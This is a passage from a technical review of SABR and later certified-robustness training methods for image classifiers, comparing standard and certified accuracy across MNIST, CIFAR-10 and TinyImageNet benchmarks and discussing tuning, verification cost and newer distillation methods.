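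Mao and colleagues designed STAPS to spread the regularization more evenly across layers, so it also tests whether doing so helps. Its clearest gain over the original SABR results was on TinyImageNet, where certified accuracy rose from 20.46% to 22.16%. But De Palma and colleagues reached 25.85% there by retuning SABR, so changing the settings raised certified accuracy about three times as much as changing the last layers' bounds. CC-IBP had higher standard and certified accuracy than the published STAPS networks in all five usual settings on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. It also took about 5 hours to train on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 39 hours for STAPS, although on different hardware. STAPS might improve with the same tuning, so these comparisons don't rule out a benefit from treating the layers differently.

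### Weighing the two readings

Losses without a small box largely reproduce the effect of moving SABR's box. Centring the box on the clean image more than halved SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255. De Palma and colleagues removed the attack from their own losses, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, by using the clean image as the attack point, and raised α to compensate. At 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 62.94% to 38.80% for CC-IBP and from 62.67% to 36.09% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, it fell by only about two points. The location of SABR's box therefore matters because the attack point matters, and a loss can use that point without putting a box around it.

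The box also does not have to lie inside the perturbation ball. For the SABR network at 2/255 in the table, De Palma and colleagues used a training radius of 4.2/255. With λ = 0.01, this put the box at more than twice the test radius in any coordinate where the attack reached the edge. Both accuracies were still higher than in the original paper. De Palma and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that SABR works by selecting the part of the ball that contains the worst input. It is good evidence against a literal version of that idea, but training against a stronger attacker may still make the network robust to the weaker one.

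The definition of expressivity doesn't fully explain the results either. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues attacked at 4.2/255 with their own losses too, but computed the IBP bounds at 2/255. The attack point can then lie outside the region the bounds cover, so their proof that the losses are expressive no longer applies. The original SABR network for this setting also broke the ordering of the losses by shrinking ReLU outputs. All these methods worked well, so the exact conditions are probably less important than being able to add a small, adjustable amount of IBP regularization to adversarial training. Showing that expressivity is essential would also require testing an inexpressive loss tuned with equal care, which the experiments don't include.

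A real difference between the losses may remain. Kaulen and colleagues found SABR and MTL-IBP complementary at small radii, with SABR better at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP better at high certified accuracy. But they found the same pattern between CC-IBP and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, even though CC-IBP has no small box. SABR and CC-IBP both apply the cross-entropy to a single combined bound, so safely classified images contribute little. The contrast with MTL-IBP may therefore come from where the averaging takes place rather than from the box, though the differences are small.

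An experiment could separate the two readings by combining them. One would run IBP on a box with ratio λ, as in SABR, and average the resulting bounds with the differences at the attack point, giving the bounds a weight w. Under the same assumptions as before, the result depends only on the product wλ:

$$(1-w)\,a_i+w\big[(1-\lambda)\,a_i+\lambda U_i\big]=(1-w\lambda)\,a_i+w\lambda\,U_i$$

If only the compromise matters, networks trained with the same product but different boxes should perform alike. Any consistent difference between them would have to come from ReLUs that change state or from attack points away from the corners, because in those cases box size can have an effect that a weight cannot reproduce. Neither De Palma and colleagues nor Kaulen and colleagues varied box size and the weight separately.

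## How accurate and how certifiable are the networks, and did the gains survive later tests?

In 2022, SABR had higher standard and certified accuracy than every certified training method Müller and colleagues compared it with, on all five of the usual benchmarks. The table lists standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The last column shows the method with the highest certified accuracy apart from SABR and IBP.

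| Benchmark | SABR | IBP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 98.84 / 97.95 | CROWN-IBP, 98.83 / 97.76 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 97.67 / 93.10 | CROWN-IBP, 98.18 / 92.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 66.84 / 52.85 | IBP-R, 78.19 / 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 48.94 / 34.97 | CROWN-IBP, 46.29 / 33.38 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85 / 20.46 | 25.92 / 17.87 | CROWN-IBP, 25.62 / 17.93 |

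Few of these margins are large, but SABR stood out by doing well at both small and large radii. On CIFAR-10, IBP-R came within a percentage point of SABR at 2/255 but certified only 27.87% at 8/255. IBP matched SABR at 8/255 but was ten points behind at 2/255.

### The same verifier for every network

Müller and colleagues verified their own networks with MN-BaB but took the other methods' figures from earlier papers. The IBP and CROWN-IBP figures came from interval bounds alone. To see how much the verification method mattered, they also ran MN-BaB on other groups' published CIFAR-10 networks.

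At 2/255, the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP rose from 54.0% to 58.2%. SABR kept its lead with 62.6%, because attacks succeeded often enough that the CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy could not exceed 59.6%. The published CROWN-IBP network had a slightly different standard accuracy from the one reported in its paper, so the 54.0% and 58.2% may describe different networks. No IBP network was available for this radius.

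At 8/255, the check removed SABR's lead in certified accuracy. MN-BaB certified 35.30% of the test images for the IBP network and 35.25% for the SABR network, a difference of five images in 10,000. SABR's only remaining gain at this radius was in standard accuracy, with 52.0% against 48.9% for IBP.

SortNet, a different kind of network that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, did better than SABR at 8/255. By construction, none of its scores can change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. If no pixel changes by more than ε, neither does any score, so a lead of more than 2ε for the correct class proves robustness. SortNet reached 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy, the latter more than five points above SABR's. On MNIST at 0.3 the two tied in certified accuracy, and on the other three benchmarks SABR was better on both measures. At 2/255, SortNet had 67.72%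 standard and 56.94% certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues note that a network of this kind can be robust to only one type of perturbation at a time.

### Equal treatment in CTBENCH

Papers commonly copied their rivals' results from earlier papers, which favoured the newest method because it had the newest verifier and the most careful tuning. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one code library, used the same network and the same kind of training schedule for each, and verified all the results with MN-BaB.

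Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in the older code. One was in gradient accumulation, which splits a large batch into parts to save memory. Existing implementations computed the batch normalization statistics on each part separately, which loses most of the benefit of a large batch. They also strengthened the ℓ1 penalty until training and validation performance roughly matched, because many published settings overfitted the training images.

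| Benchmark | SABR | IBP | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.87 / 98.26 | TAPS, 99.16 / 98.52 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.54 / 93.80 | TAPS, 98.56 / 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 67.49 / 55.99 | MTL-IBP, 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 48.51 / 35.28 | MTL-IBP, 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 26.77 / 19.82 | MTL-IBP, 35.97 / 27.73 |

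SABR's certified accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. IBP's rose more, by up to 3.1 points, so SABR's lead shrank on every benchmark. On MNIST at 0.3, SABR now trails IBP by 0.12 points, a difference too small to be meaningful. Its lead at 2/255 fell from 10.0 points to 7.6, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

The benchmark probably understates SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, where even CROWN-IBP certified more images (22.14%) and MTL-IBP was almost seven points ahead of SABR. Mao and colleagues ran every method in the same code but left SABR's λ at 0.4 for this dataset. De Palma and colleagues had already certified 25.85% with λ = 0.01.

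At 2/255, tuning raised SABR's certified accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered its standard accuracy by 1.4. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values each kind of accuracy, and a table with one network per method isn't enough to decide.

### Comparing whole fronts

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared methods over the whole range of trade-offs. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both standard and certified accuracy and better in one of them. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front. At 2/255, SABR's original network (79.24% standard, 62.84% certified) and the CTBENCH one (77.86% and 63.61%) don't dominate each other. Kaulen and colleagues found a network that dominates both, with 81.96% and 64.11%.

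Their automatic search covered IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, with three runs of 100 trials for each method and benchmark. Every run began with ten random configurations. A statistical model then predicted standard and certified accuracy from the training settings, and the search tried the configuration predicted to extend the front the most. Minimum accuracies kept the search away from useless extremes, such as SABR with a box so small that it amounts to adversarial training. At 2/255, for example, a network needed at least 60% standard and 40% certified accuracy.

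The search used certified accuracies from IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues then verified networks on the resulting fronts with the complete verifier αβ-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If a front had more than five networks, they grouped those with nearly identical accuracies and verified one from each group.

For comparison with earlier work, they picked networks from SABR's front that came close to the published trade-offs or improved on them:

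| Benchmark | Müller and colleagues | 2026 counterpart | Mao and colleagues | 2026 counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 98.77 / 93.43 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.75 / 93.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85 / 20.46 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |

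(Kaulen and colleagues list 92.98% as the original certified accuracy on MNIST. The table has the 93.40% that Müller and colleagues reported, which leaves no real improvement on that benchmark.)

At 2/255, SABR gained 2.7 points of standard accuracy and 1.3 points of certified accuracy over the original network. At 8/255, it gained only standard accuracy, and the second counterpart gained 3.4 points of it but lost 1.1 points of certified accuracy. The TinyImageNet network certifies 41% more images than the original and is almost twelve points more accurate. Some of this improvement may come from the image size, since Müller and colleagues cropped the images to 56 by 56 pixels and Kaulen and colleagues used the full 64 by 64.

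When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR on CIFAR-10 with its original settings in their own library, standard accuracy was 79.66% at 2/255 and 51.67% at 8/255. These results are close to the published values, so the new software doesn't explain the gains on CIFAR-10. The group also trained with batches of 512 images, four times the usual size for CIFAR-10, although larger batches had lowered accuracy in their preliminary tests.

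### Which method leads where

Each cell in the next table gives both ends of a method's front, first the network with the highest standard accuracy and then the one with the highest certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 83.1 / 60.0 to 79.9 / 64.5 | 59.1 / 28.7 to 54.9 / 35.0 | 42.3 / 23.1 to 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.5 / 62.8 to 79.1 / 64.6 | 58.8 / 32.6 to 51.9 / 35.7 | 39.8 / 30.5 to 39.8 / 30.7 |
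| CROWN-IBP | 79.5 / 54.1 to 76.3 / 60.9 | 61.4 / 28.7 to 49.7 / 34.8 | 32.4 / 20.7 to 30.8 / 22.2 |
| IBP | 75.3 / 54.3 to 69.2 / 56.0 | 62.2 / 28.3 to 51.0 / 35.4 | 34.2 / 20.8 to 31.9 / 21.8 |

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front of all four methods, SABR at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP leads in certified accuracy by 0.1 points, well within the spread between training runs. SABR's lead in standard accuracy is more convincing, because its network with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy beats the MTL-IBP network with the highest standard accuracy by 0.4 and 1.3 points. The gaps are larger on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 1.8 points higher and SABR's standard accuracy is up to 2.5 points higher.

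At radius 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front of standard and certified accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP certify the most images where standard accuracy is high, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better where certified accuracy is high. The differences are modest throughout. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

IBP owes part of its good showing to a feature that later work had dropped. Gowal and colleagues' original method mixed in the ordinary loss:

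$$\mathcal{L}=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

Here the ordinary loss is taken at the clean image. Later papers set κ to zero, whereas Kaulen and colleagues let the search choose it. The search space defines the final κ as a fraction of the starting value, and judging by the numbers, their tables appear to list that fraction. If so, the three IBP networks they describe at 8/255 ended training with 46% to 72% of the weight on the ordinary loss. So "plain IBP" on these fronts also combines two losses, though it uses no attack or small box.

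The table below shows how SABR's lead over IBP, in percentage points, changed over time. For 2026, it compares the networks with the highest certified accuracy among those Kaulen and colleagues list for each method.

| Benchmark | 2022: standard, certified | CTBENCH: standard, certified | 2026: standard, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | +0.4, +0.3 | +0.2, +0.1 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | +1.1, +0.3 | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.2, −0.5 |
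| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +12.4, +10.0 | +10.4, +7.6 | +10.7, +8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +3.4, +0.2 | +4.2, +0.1 | +4.0, −0.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +2.9, +2.6 | +3.8, +1.1 | +8.7, +7.0 |

SABR's gains at small radii on colour images held up in later tests, and on TinyImageNet they were much larger than the original paper had shown. At 8/255 the gain in standard accuracy held up too, but the table overstates SABR's advantage because the IBP front also contains a network with 52.6% standard and 35.1% certified accuracy. SABR's best certified network has 2.3 points more standard accuracy than that one and about the same certified accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues found all the leading methods so close together that they suspect a ceiling for interval-based training. They used a time limit of 300 seconds on that dataset, so its certified accuracies could still rise a little with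 a longer limit.

### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, which inflates their main results. On 10,000 images, a certified accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The best of 300 networks is likely to be one that happens to suit those images, and it would do slightly worse on new ones.

To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the whole search on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images as a validation set and used the test images only for the final evaluation. The fronts tuned on the test set dominated the new ones for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these networks generalize. Part of the drop could instead come from training on fewer images, unless the networks were retrained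 on the full set afterwards.

This also affects the comparison between 2022 and 2026. Searching over 300 networks can overfit the test set more than trying a few settings by hand, so part of SABR's improvement of 1.3 certified points at 2/255 may be an artefact. The eight-point difference on TinyImageNet is too large to explain this way.

The search also trains each configuration only once, so a lucky run can put a mediocre configuration on the Pareto front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations for 2/255 with three random seeds, some dominated others. They treat differences of up to half a point from published results as ties.

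### The cost of the proofs

Verifying the 11 networks on SABR's front at 2/255 took 1,585 hours, an average of about six days per network on one H100 graphics card. That is about seven times the 227 hours spent on the search that produced them, which included training and screening all 300 networks.

SABR networks are slow to verify when their boxes are small. At 2/255, αβ-CROWN needed an average of 52 seconds per image for the SABR networks and 7 for the IBP networks. At 8/255, where SABR's bounds are almost as tight as IBP's, it averaged 16 seconds for SABR and 14 for IBP.

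Much of this time is spent on images that the verifier never decides. With a limit of 1,000 seconds and an average of 52, at most about one image in twenty can have run out of time, but those images could account for nearly all the time spent. This is why a limit of 100 seconds saved about 86% of the time. On TinyImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was enough to find the same front and cut the time from 888 to 445 hours. A shorter limit slightly lowers certified accuracy, so the long one is still useful for final figures.

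Kaulen and colleagues would like the field to train networks that take little compute to verify, instead of certifying more images by using ever longer time limits. SABR conflicts with that goal at small radii, where it gains accuracy by leaving more of the work to the verifier.

### SABR among the best methods of 2026

Some of the strongest recent results come from distillation, in which a network (the student) learns from the outputs of another that has already been trained (the teacher). *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces a method of this kind called AD-CERT. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. The student minimizes

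$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x^*)\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

P is a network's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The first term therefore trains the student to give the attacked image x* the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image x. The second term is the IBP loss over the whole ball. AD-CERT uses no small box, and its formula is the same as MTL-IBP's except that the teacher's probabilities replace the correct label.

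This replacement gives the adversarial part of the loss a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to the correct class and 10% to the only other one, this part is lowest when the student scores the correct class ln 9, or about 2.2, above the other. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the difference grows. The paper suggests that a finite target makes the loss smoother, but it doesn't test this explanation separately.

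CC-DIST, from De Palma's 2026 paper, adds feature matching to CC-IBP, the same kind that SABR-Dist adds to SABR. It matches the network's internal features instead of its output probabilities. The table compares both methods with SortNet and the networks with the highest certified accuracy on the 2026 fronts.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR (2026 front) | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
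| MTL-IBP (2026 front) | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

The distillation paper compares AD-CERT with the SABR networks from CTBENCH. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 1.5 points higher at 2/255, 0.5 points higher at 8/255 and 7.2 points higher on TinyImageNet. Against the retuned SABR networks, AD-CERT's lead at 2/255 shrinks to 0.6 points, with slightly lower standard accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the retuned SABR networks have higher standard and certified accuracy than AD-CERT, and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's.

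CC-DIST is harder for SABR to match. On TinyImageNet, the SABR network with 42.10% standard and 27.42% certified accuracy trails CC-DIST by 1.7 and 0.5 points. At 2/255, the SABR network with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy effectively ties with CC-DIST, with 0.4 points more standard accuracy and 0.5 points less certified accuracy.

These comparisons across papers are rough. The SABR and MTL-IBP figures come from 300 trials scored on the evaluation images. The distillation methods used less exhaustive searches, but they also need a trained teacher. The distillation paper's controlled comparison used AD-CERT's settings and teacher for both AD-CERT and CC-DIST. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-DIST reached 59.80%, almost five points less than De Palma had reported for CC-DIST. A new method's lead is weak evidence that it is better when the older method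 was run with settings taken from another method, and SABR's history on TinyImageNet is an example.

At 8/255, none of the newer methods for ReLU networks comes near the 40.39% certified accuracy that SortNet already had in 2022. The best certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose by 0.7 points, from SABR's 35.13% in 2022 to AD-CERT's 35.84%. SortNet's standard accuracy was about as high as that of the best certified SABR network in 2026.

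### Other networks and other perturbations

Nearly all of these results concern small images, one seven-layer convolutional network and changes of at most ε per pixel. The trial on variational autoencoders is an exception. The encoder in these networks maps an image to a mean and a standard deviation for each of a few dozen latent coordinates. The network then draws a random point from these normal distributions, and a decoder turns the point into an image. Because the output is random, finding the worst case over the ball means considering infinitely many distributions.

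CIVET, the training method from *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, reduces VAE certification to interval bound propagation (IBP). It first uses IBP to bound the means and standard deviations that the encoder outputs. From these bounds, it computes a box that contains the random latent point with a chosen probability under every distribution the bounds allow. It then propagates this box through the decoder with IBP to bound the reconstruction error. In the paper's tests, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 95%, whereas a certificate for a classifier is absolute.

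With SABR, the encoder starts from a small box instead of the full ball. This narrows the intervals for the means and standard deviations, and should make the latent box smaller. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gives an error of 0.0041 on clean images. In the preliminary test at 8/255, using the small box recovered a little over a third of the accuracy lost to certified training, while the certified error barely changed. This resembles SABR's results for classifiers at the same radius, but comes from a single small test.

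Training against per-pixel changes doesn't prepare a network equally well for other attacks, such as changing a few pixels a lot or limiting the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) presents CURE, which trains on more than one kind of perturbation, and uses SABR as a baseline for robustness to several such limits at once. CURE's largest gains over SABR in this combined robustness are 10.6% for TinyImageNet, 25.8% for CIFAR-10 and 32.0% for MNIST. CURE also does better against perturbations that neither method trained on, with gains on CIFAR-10 of up to 6.8% for geometric changes and 16% for patches.

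An attacker may also be weaker than the one SABR defends against. A universal perturbation is a single change that has to work on many images, such as a fixed pattern over a camera lens. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) proves that an image is safe from such attacks if no perturbation within the limit fools the network on both that image and another in the batch. The network may still misclassify the image under a perturbation made specially for it. Training for this weaker requirement can constrain a network less, whereas SABR keeps the full requirement and changes how training approximates it.
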